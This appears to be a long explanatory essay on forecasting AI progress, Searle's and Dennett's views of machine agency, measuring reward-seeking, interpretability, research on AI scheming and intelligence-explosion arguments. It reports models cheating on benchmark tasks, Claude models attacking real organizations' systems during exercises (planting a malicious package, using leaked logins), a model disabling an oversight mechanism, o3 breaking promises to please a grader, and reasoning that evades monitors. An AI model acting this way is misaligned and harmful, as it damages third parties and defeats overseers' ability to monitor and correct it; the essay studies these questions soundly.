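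A time horizon describes a model's performance on a particular set of tasks. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged the set in January 2026, the estimates for some older models fell by 35 to 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. GPT-5's earlier estimate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the revision added more than an hour even though the model had not changed.

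An error in one model's horizon hardly affects the forecast when the curve is this steep. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a 55 per cent increase equals just over two months of progress. It matters more that the estimates for older and newer models moved in opposite directions. If an older model's horizon falls by 57 per cent and GPT-5's rises by 55 per cent, the ratio between them becomes 3.6 times as large, so progress looks much faster.

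The analysis matters too, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that it matters more as models run out of tasks they can't do. Correcting one statistical mistake in March 2026 lowered recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. METR now considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long.

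In June 2026, METR couldn't give a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports three estimates:

- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure;
- about 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to nearly a year and a half of progress at the faster rate and nearly three years at the slower one. Which estimate to use depends on what we want to know. A customer who needs working software would count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what a model might do to achieve a goal could reasonably be more interested in the other figures.

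Curves therefore involve choices, just as definitions of AGI do. But METR publishes its methods and much of its data, so a forecaster who disagrees with a choice can often redo the calculation, which isn't possible with the forecast "AGI 2027."

### What a curve leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and a lot of background knowledge. A model with a horizon of eight hours on these tasks therefore can't necessarily do a day of a person's work. METR compares its figures to what a new hire or a freelancer could do, and has found that models do worse when tasks are messier.

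METR has also found that horizons in other subjects grow at similar exponential rates but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software, the field would be two years behind if horizons grow tenfold a year, and a little over four if they grow threefold. This resembles the example of the three scores, in which abilities rise together but remain far apart.

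So a forecaster can partly infer the rate of improvement in one field from the rate in another, but not the level of performance. This projectibility is limited and, like the general factor in AI models, may reflect little more than how much developers spend.

Even within software, a task's length, meaning the time it takes people, is an incomplete measure of its difficulty for a model. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty for the model, its results would be mixed on most of these tasks. So a forecaster who knows only a new task's length will often be wrong about whether a particular model can do it.

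A smooth curve can also hide a threshold in what people can do with a system. If a project has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the whole, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish the project 35 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, it will finish 90 per cent of the time. Someone who tracked only single steps would see a gain of nine points and could miss that the model now completes most projects instead of failing most of them.

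This is a good reason to keep predicting dates for some events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when there will be an Automated Coder, its term for an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model predicted this event from METR's measurements, so the group had to judge how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The event matters because of what might follow if AI then sped up its own improvement, and we could easily miss it if we looked only at the curve. But the forecast has the weaknesses of both methods, since it can fail if the curve bends or if the group chose the wrong point on it.

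### What old forecasts can tell us

Some of these forecasts would change if people and machines shared one kind of intelligence. The forecast for eight-hour software tasks would stay the same, because METR measures those directly, but roughly the same date would apply to eight-hour tasks in accounting or law. The dates for "every task" and "every occupation" would be close together, even for someone who pictured the hardest job. AI would learn to do the last jobs soon after the first.

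Old forecasts allow a rough check. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. Their respondents expected AI to need another 17 years before it could wire a new house and 27 before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, the longest wait for any of the tasks. Robots don't yet seem to be wiring houses, but AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than three years after the survey, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

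The respondents apparently assumed that AI would master last whatever people find hardest. That would be reasonable if people and AI had the same kind of intelligence, but the assumption failed badly here. One task can't refute it, though, and wiring a house also requires a good robot body, which is arguably not a matter of intelligence.

Mathematics also provides evidence in the other direction. In August 2025 Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, estimated that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought solving problems with known answers might not lead to new insights. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*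 that leading forecasters were also doubtful, and in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one that year.

In this case, ability carried over to a new kind of problem better than the forecasters expected. Someone who believed in a general mathematical ability would have made a better forecast. But open problems and benchmark problems are both mathematics, so we learn little from this about whether the ability extends to contracts or wiring.

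Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in many other areas. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in a tournament that began in 2022 gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. Todd found that most forecasts for programming benchmarks, time horizons and AI companies' revenue were also too low. This could be because a single general ability grew faster than expected, or because investment and computing power did. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This fits the view that progress in mathematics and coding doesn't carry over to most work, although businesses can also be slow to use what AI can already do.

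Todd extended trends and his FrontierMath forecast was still far too low, so the record doesn't show that extending trends always works better than predicting events. He says he placed many of his forecasts about halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and progress stayed on the faster one. But he could see this within months, and his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected for it.

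The Institute's panelists got an answer even sooner. For the longest 80 per cent horizon at the end of 2026, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. METR published its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. An expert who forecast AGI for 2050 may have to wait decades to learn whether that was a good estimate, and will then depend on the other panelists to agree that AGI has arrived.

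## Is a system less dangerous if its intelligence is only attributed to it?

People who try to predict when AI will match human abilities are often worried about what it will do afterwards. In 2014 the philosopher John Searle argued that one of these worries was confused. He was reviewing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warns that machines far more intelligent than people might act against us. His review, "What Your Computer Can't Know", appeared in The New York Review of Books. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

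1. Some things, such as mountains, exist whatever anyone thinks. Others, such as money, depend on people's attitudes.
2. When a computer adds 2 and 2, its circuits only change state. The result is "4" only because people read it that way.
3. A machine's computation, and any intelligence that consists of computation, is therefore observer-relative.
4. Real beliefs, desires and motives do not depend on an observer. They require consciousness, which computers lack.
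5. Computers therefore have no motives or agency of their own.
6. A machine could set out to destroy us only if it had a real motive.
7. So superintelligent computers will not rise against us.

COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)* recounts the example of adding 2 and 2. As Preston reconstructs the reasoning behind it, computing means handling symbols, and nothing in physics makes a voltage a symbol. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle compared the information in a computer to that in a book or a temperature gauge. He thought such information existed only because of conscious minds.

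### Harm without malice

Even if steps 1 to 5 are true, the conclusion could be false, because step 6 is wrong if "rise against us" just means doing us great harm. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replies that the danger of AI lies in its behavior, whether or not it is conscious. Searle agreed that a computer could fly an airplane without being conscious. Such a computer could also kill the passengers by flying into a mountain, even though it had no motives.

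Searle could answer that a computer would need something like a motive to work steadily towards our destruction. Perhaps it would, but this state would only need to steer the machine towards the same result in varied circumstances. Deep Blue presumably did not want to win at chess in Searle's sense, but it still beat Kasparov. Searle's argument shows at most that machines lack conscious motives, not that they lack states that steer behaviour in the same way.

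According to Ned O'Gorman in The Hedgehog Review (2014), Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognized, but found it unrealistic that computers would decide to do this themselves. He seems to have considered only two possibilities, that someone programs a machine to do harm or that the machine consciously wants to. But developers train most of a modern model's behavior rather than programming it. They reward certain results, and the model can learn ways of getting the reward that nobody intended. Hibbard gives two examples that require no malice: a machine might delude itself about what it observes, or it might alter the people whose approval it is supposed to earn.

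Searle's point may still matter for blame. If machines have no conscious motives, it makes little sense to punish them, and the people who build and use them are responsible for what the machines do. His point may also matter for whether a machine can be wronged.

His point could also serve as a warning against predicting a machine's behavior from human behavior. A person who wants to destroy others may hate them, hide the plan and seek revenge if it fails, and we should not assume that a machine pursuing the same result would do all of this. But which human tendencies carry over to machines is a factual question, and we could not answer it by showing that a machine's intelligence is observer-relative.

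### What did the models believe?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises where they had to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

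Nobody had told the models to attack these organizations, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. Searle could fairly say that no machine had risen against anyone, but that would probably not have reassured the owners of the database.

To prevent another incident, though, it helps to know why the models did it. In July the company said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The reasoning Mythos 5 wrote as it worked supported this, because it kept calling the internet a simulation. But Mythos 5 would have acted the same way if it had been indifferent to whether the targets were real. Clearer information about its surroundings should stop a model that attacks real targets by mistake, but not one that is indifferent.

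Researchers tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the evidence in front of it. In one test, which restarted it just before it committed to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of reruns without signs that it was dealing with real systems, and in about 88 per cent with them. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns either way.

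The researchers then added a line stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. After reading this, the model never continued with its original approach, but in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Neither explanation fits these results well. An honestly mistaken model should have become more cautious as the evidence mounted, and an indifferent one should not have stopped because of one sentence. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reading of the evidence was biased. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgement in its reasoning only about 1 per cent of the time.

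Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their stated beliefs. Automated monitors can make the same mistake. One set of monitors that read models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described everything as simulated.

### The coin at the end of the level

On Dennett's account, a model has whatever beliefs and goals best predict its behavior. The researchers who reran Mythos 5 were looking for a better prediction, so he could accept everything they found. His account also lets people ask how well they can predict a machine by treating it as an agent, instead of arguing about whether it "really" is one.

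However, the most serious worries about AI concern situations that have not happened yet. Suppose we have correctly predicted everything a system has done so far by treating it as an agent, but it has never had a chance to take control from people. If being an agent only means that such predictions work, we can't use the fact that the system is an agent as a reason to expect them to keep working when it gets that chance.

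*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example of a program that learned to play a video game by earning a reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predicted the same behavior. If an observer had started out thinking the first explanation three times as likely as the second, the odds under Bayes' rule would still have been three to one after a million games. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right.

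A defender of the intentional stance could say that the correct attribution must also predict behavior in new situations. This is a sensible requirement, and Dennett probably intended it when he wrote of predicting behavior "reliably". But we can't use it to identify the correct attribution before the new situation arrives. For that we need other evidence, such as how the system works inside, how its developers trained it, or what it does when someone moves the coin on purpose.

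### Looking for the goal inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer by what happens inside it. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for anything. A simple thermostat is not an optimizer either, even though we can predict its behavior by supposing that it wants a warm room.

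This definition helps predict what a system will do in new situations. For example, one program might always move right, while another searches the possible routes and takes the one that ends furthest to the right. They behave identically until they reach a wall that they can only get round by first going left. The first program then keeps running into the wall, while the second turns back. Anyone who knew which program searched could have predicted this without having seen either one reach a wall. By the same reasoning, an AI system that searches for plans could find a way round a safeguard it had never encountered.

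The definition may leave out some dangerous systems, though. A model that had learned thousands of separate habits could do a lot of damage without searching for anything. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on where we draw its boundary. Language models often write down several plans and compare them before acting. A model that does this searches internally if its notes count as part of the system, but it may not if the system is only the neural network.

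### Moving the coin for a language model

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a similar test on language models. Developers train these models partly by having an automated grader score their answers and making high-scoring behavior more likely. A model could learn from this to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The second tendency, called reward-seeking, is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what people want.

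The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as invented news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
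3. They give both copies the same tasks.
4. They compare how often each copy does the thing in question. The more closely the behavior follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been simpler, but models can recognize such a statement as a test. One model sided with the users because it reasoned that the graders would reward this.

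The second authority is necessary because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They also tried it on a model whose training by another group had led it to cheat on programming tests. That model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

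They then applied it to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Most of the preferences concerned trivial programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and an invented European law, the results changed much less.

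In a further test, this time of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
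|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version was more sensitive to the grader in the tests involving quotation marks and promises, which have little in common except that a grader might care about them. It was also more sensitive in another test, where it could falsify reports. We would expect this if reward-seeking were a real property that carried over from one kind of task to another. Reward-seeking comes in degrees, and Højmark and colleagues measure it relative to a particular set of tasks, but whether a model has it is not a matter of opinion.

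The evidence that it carries over is still limited. It comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, the documents might simply not have affected the model's behavior. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they lost their power over it, which is the situation that worries people like Bostrom.

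### How far can anyone read the mechanism?

Looking inside the model could help distinguish the two, though researchers can so far do this only in part. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translates activations into English using two copies of the model. The first copy turns the numbers into a description, and the second estimates the numbers from the description alone. The pair is trained to bring that estimate close to the original numbers, so the first copy learns to include information that helps the second.

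When they used this on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. But training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true, and Anthropic warns that they can contain made-up details. In the Mythos 5 incident, similar tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. The descriptions also have to be interpreted, since one that mentions a test might mean that the model believes it is being tested, or only that it has considered the idea.

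Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms inside AI models. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

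One of Lindsey's reasons is that models may increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read activations are therefore becoming more necessary, although Anthropic says the tools' results can still be hard to interpret with confidence.

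Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that networks are much less tangled than researchers had feared, and he thinks it is now possible to understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Understanding those neurons would help a great deal, but it would not by itself show whether a network searches for plans, or what objective it uses to choose between them.

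### Water bird

Researchers have misread minds unlike their own before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She seemed to have invented a name for it, but she might just have been naming the water and then the bird. Showing her a swan on dry land would have been one way to check.

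The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. But when he analyzed recordings of Nim's exchanges with his trainers, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive plea for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They ask for fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions, clearer theories and less unwarranted talk of mental states, because they take the risks seriously. In one of the experiments they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This is good evidence that the model could disable the mechanism, but weaker evidence that it would do so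 without such encouragement.

The reward-seeking experiment does better by these standards. It includes opposite conditions, an authority that should matter little, and an earlier version of the same model for comparison. Højmark and colleagues write about what models "believe", but a reader who objects to the word can replace it with a description of the documents used to train each copy, and the numbers will be the same.

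Over-attribution can also make AI seem safer than it is. Anthropic's July statement said its models had made an innocent mistake, but later experiments made that explanation harder to accept. In The Hedgehog Review, O'Gorman worried less about future machines with real intelligence than about people's existing habit of behaving as though computers had beliefs and desires.

### What to expect from the next model

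When a developer is deciding what to change after an incident, Searle's view directs attention to the people who set up and supervised the system. That might have been enough in this case, because Anthropic thinks isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But the view does little to help predict what a model will do with access that someone deliberately gave it.

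The intentional stance is useful for predicting what a system will do. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions during its incident. Someone who thought of it as trying to open an account could have guessed that it would look for a phone number, without knowing anything about its activations. But several attributions can fit the same record, and people may choose the most reassuring one.

A definition based on mechanism could justify predictions about situations nobody has seen, but researchers can't yet reliably check whether a leading model meets the definition. Experiments like Højmark's are practical now, but they cover only situations someone thinks to create.

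If recklessness in AI models were a natural kind, we would expect lessons from one model to apply to the next. The incidents give this only mixed support. In all three that Anthropic studied in depth, reminders about which systems the model could attack became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5, for example, stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. But the models had gone wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to go ahead when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route after reading a line stating that the target was real, but Opus 4.7 would have learned nothing new from that line.

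## Does the case for a sudden jump in AI require intelligence to be one thing?

Developers would have much less time to learn from one model before the next arrived if AI systems took over the work of designing their successors. The classic argument that progress would then become explosive comes from the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's. As Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, presents it, it runs roughly like this:

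1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 4 implicit, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out.

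Step 1 compares the machine with people at every activity, so it doesn't have to treat intelligence as a single quantity or decide how much each activity counts. The word "better" in steps 3 and 4 introduces the single quantity. A machine that is excellent at design might design a superb chess program that can't design anything. The chain continues only if each machine is better at designing than the last, and it leads to step 5 only if other abilities improve along with design. Both conditions hold automatically if intelligence is one quantity, but otherwise each needs its own argument.

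Good knew that something could be strong in one ability and weak in another. He wrote that machines were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but that people had more imagination.

### A capacity that improves itself

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing arguments. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first assumes that every system has a measurable level of intelligence, then shows how to do without this assumption. His revised argument needs only three things:

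- a capacity *G* such that any increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*;
- the ability of people to create systems with more *G* than they have themselves;
- a capacity *H* that we care about, which rises if *G* rises far enough.

*G* might be programming ability, for example, and *H* some kind of reasoning. Unless something such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest intervenes, *G* will explode and *H* will rise with it.

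The link between *G* and *H* can be quite loose. If *G* grows by 10 per cent in each generation of machines, it will pass a hundred times its original level after 49 generations. If *H* reached a hundred times its original level only when *G* had reached a thousand times its own, that would take 73 generations, only 24 more.

*H* doesn't have to rise in the machines doing the designing. Chalmers doubts that better designers would be happier, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they would be better at creating happy systems.

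This replaces a claim about what intelligence is with a claim about projectibility, that we can infer growth in *H* from growth in *G*. Chalmers admits that correlations among human abilities may not hold in machines, and calls the extent of the correlation an open question. But he needs the correlation to hold in only one type of system that people can build.

### When the gains grow and when they shrink

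The first condition is about whether each gain leads to another at least as large. Suppose that generation *n* has a capacity *x*ₙ and improves on it by a fraction *g*ₙ. Then

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ × (1 + *g*ₙ) and *g*ₙ₊₁ = *p* × *g*ₙ

where *p* is how much of each percentage gain carries over to the next. Starting from a capacity of 100 and a gain of 10 per cent, the results depend heavily on *p*:

| *p* | First three gains | Capacity after 10 generations | Capacity after 20 generations |
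|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 121 | 121 |
| 0.9 | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 188 | 235 |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 259 | 673 |
| 1.1 | 10%, 11%, 12.1% | 436 | about 13,400 |

The first row is Chalmers's own example of how an explosion could fail. If *p* is constant and below 1, capacity approaches a ceiling, which is about 265 when *p* is 0.9. When *p* is above 1, the percentage gains keep growing.

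Chalmers notes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. In the third row, for instance, the logarithm of capacity rises by the same amount each generation, which looks like steady progress. So someone who predicts an explosion should say which quantity will explode and why that quantity matters.

How sudden a jump would be also depends on how long each generation takes. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined machines that double their speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on. They would double infinitely many times in four years. Ord shows that nothing like this can happen if each generation takes a fixed time, however large the improvements are. If every generation needed a three-month training run, the twenty generations in the table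 would take five years.

### Counting researchers

Many recent models of an intelligence explosion use efficiency, meaning how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, instead of a measure of intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips.

These models have a rough counterpart to *p*, called the returns to research effort, or *r*. If *r* is 1.5 and research effort grows by 10 per cent a year for long enough, efficiency will grow by 15 per cent a year. Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows as fast as efficiency, so research effort also grows by 15 per cent a year. This pushes efficiency growth towards 22.5 per cent, and so on. If *r* is 0.8, the growth rates shrink instead.

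*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But the estimates are very uncertain, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judged earlier evidence from software research inconclusive.

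Ord calls this an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because in the models the amount of research labor grows but the researchers don't get smarter. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its own intelligence. This version also depends least on what intelligence is, because nobody has to rank the automated researchers on a scale as long as they can do the whole job.

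Uneven abilities matter if AI can't do all of the research itself. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research could never go more than ten times faster, however many machines did the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a version of this limit. In the model, research capacity depends on the smaller of two rates: how fast the effective supply of computing power grows as technology improves, and how fast the limit set by human-only tasks rises as their share of the work shrinks. If a developer's models kept getting cheaper to run but never became able to do the last few tasks, the second rate would limit its research.

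Computing power may also be a bottleneck, because researchers need it for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that how much this limits progress depends heavily on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If they mostly can't, software improvements alone produce an explosion only under conditions so favorable that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced one anyway.

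### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines could approach the human level. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the assumptions about growth instead, for five reasons:

- Sustained exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
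- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the energy a circuit can take before it overheats.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

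In support of the last point, Thorstad cites research in which exponential increases in computing power led only to linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and in tasks such as weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether this counts as slow growth depends on the scale, as Chalmers warned. Thorstad can fairly reply that the people who predict an explosion should be the ones to choose a scale and defend it.

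Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's main evidence that *p* is at least 1. Chalmers wrote that a small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also says Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers. Chalmers can avoid the second criticism by letting *G* be design ability, but then the example doesn't help him much because, as Thorstad says, it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

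The best reply to the point about ideas comes from a commenter on the forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, who argued that progress can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, as long as the supply of AI research grows faster than the difficulty. This is what an *r* above 1 means. The commenter also thought that the strongest arguments rely on the falling price of a year's worth of research rather than on intelligence.

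In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying. One reader objected to their assumption that doubling computing power doubles the number of researchers, because copies of one AI would share blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and have new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. Both points seem right. The reader's point is about variety, which a model with a single number for research labor can't represent.

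### Is there a core to general intelligence?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a different claim that is easy to confuse with Good's. They think general intelligence has a core, and that a system which acquires this core will become good at many things together. This could happen without any machine designing another.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares guessed that some team would eventually build an AI that generalized far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without separate training for its most impressive feats. He called this a "sharp left turn" and feared that the system's good behavior would not generalize as far as its abilities.

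Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. Prediction means working out what you will observe, and steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A driver predicts that a traffic light is about to change, and steers by choosing a route to the airport.

This definition is useful, but it doesn't show that there is a core. A weather model predicts and a chess program steers, and neither can do much else. To establish a core, we also need to show that one set of methods works for predicting and steering almost everywhere. That is somewhat plausible, because some methods, such as checking a guess against the evidence or breaking a problem into parts, do help in nearly every subject.

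Their best-known evidence is human evolution. People reached the Moon with brains that evolved for surviving and reproducing, not for building rockets. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, so a fairly modest change seems to have produced an enormous range of abilities.

But people with brains like ours lived for a few hundred thousand years before anyone built a rocket, and nobody who grew up alone could build one. Much of the jump came from culture. Quintin Pope made this objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), arguing that most of what an animal learns dies with it, so humans gained enormously when they began to pass on what they knew. Developers already train AI on humanity's accumulated writing, so he expected no similar gain for AI.

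Culture can't be the whole explanation. Washoe the chimpanzee also had human teachers but learned far less from them than a child would, so human brains must differ in some way that lets them absorb culture. But that difference could consist of several changes that evolved over a long time. We also have only one species as evidence.

Abilities could jump together even without a core. In the mutualism model that van der Maas and colleagues proposed for human abilities, each ability helps the others to grow. If two abilities would each reach a limit *K* alone, and each adds a fraction *m* of its level to the other, both end up at *K* ÷ (1 − *m*). With a limit of 3, they reach 6 when *m* is 0.5, 30 when it is 0.9 and 300 when it is 0.99. So a small increase in *m* could look just like the arrival of a core when *m* is already close to 1. A sudden, broad jump therefore wouldn't prove that intelligence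 was one thing, though nobody has shown that AI models are close to that point.

### Superpowers

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that "superintelligence" is a confused idea in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog. Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences between people, but considers it irrelevant to AI. He compares it to an overall pentathlon score. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, but that correlation doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody could use it to design a superathlete. He adds that if superintelligence just meant very high scores on IQ tests, it arrived in the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

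Pinker also compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. We can all imagine, and would recognize, someone who flies, sees through walls and has enormous strength. Engineers have built machines that do each of these things, but the machines work by unrelated methods rather than through a single thing called "superpower."

Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), replies that an idea is coherent if we could recognize an example of it. He suggests a mind that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Whether physics allows such a mind is a separate question, and he sees no reason why it shouldn't. The width of the birth canal and the body's limited energy restricted the size of the human brain, which didn't evolve for algebraic number theory.

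His best example is the computer, a single mechanism that can be used to play music, talk to friends, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. A skeptic in the nineteenth century could have mocked the idea of such a device, since these tasks have so little in common. The example shows that a list of unrelated-looking abilities can't settle whether intelligence is one thing, though it doesn't show that intelligence is like computing rather than like superpowers.

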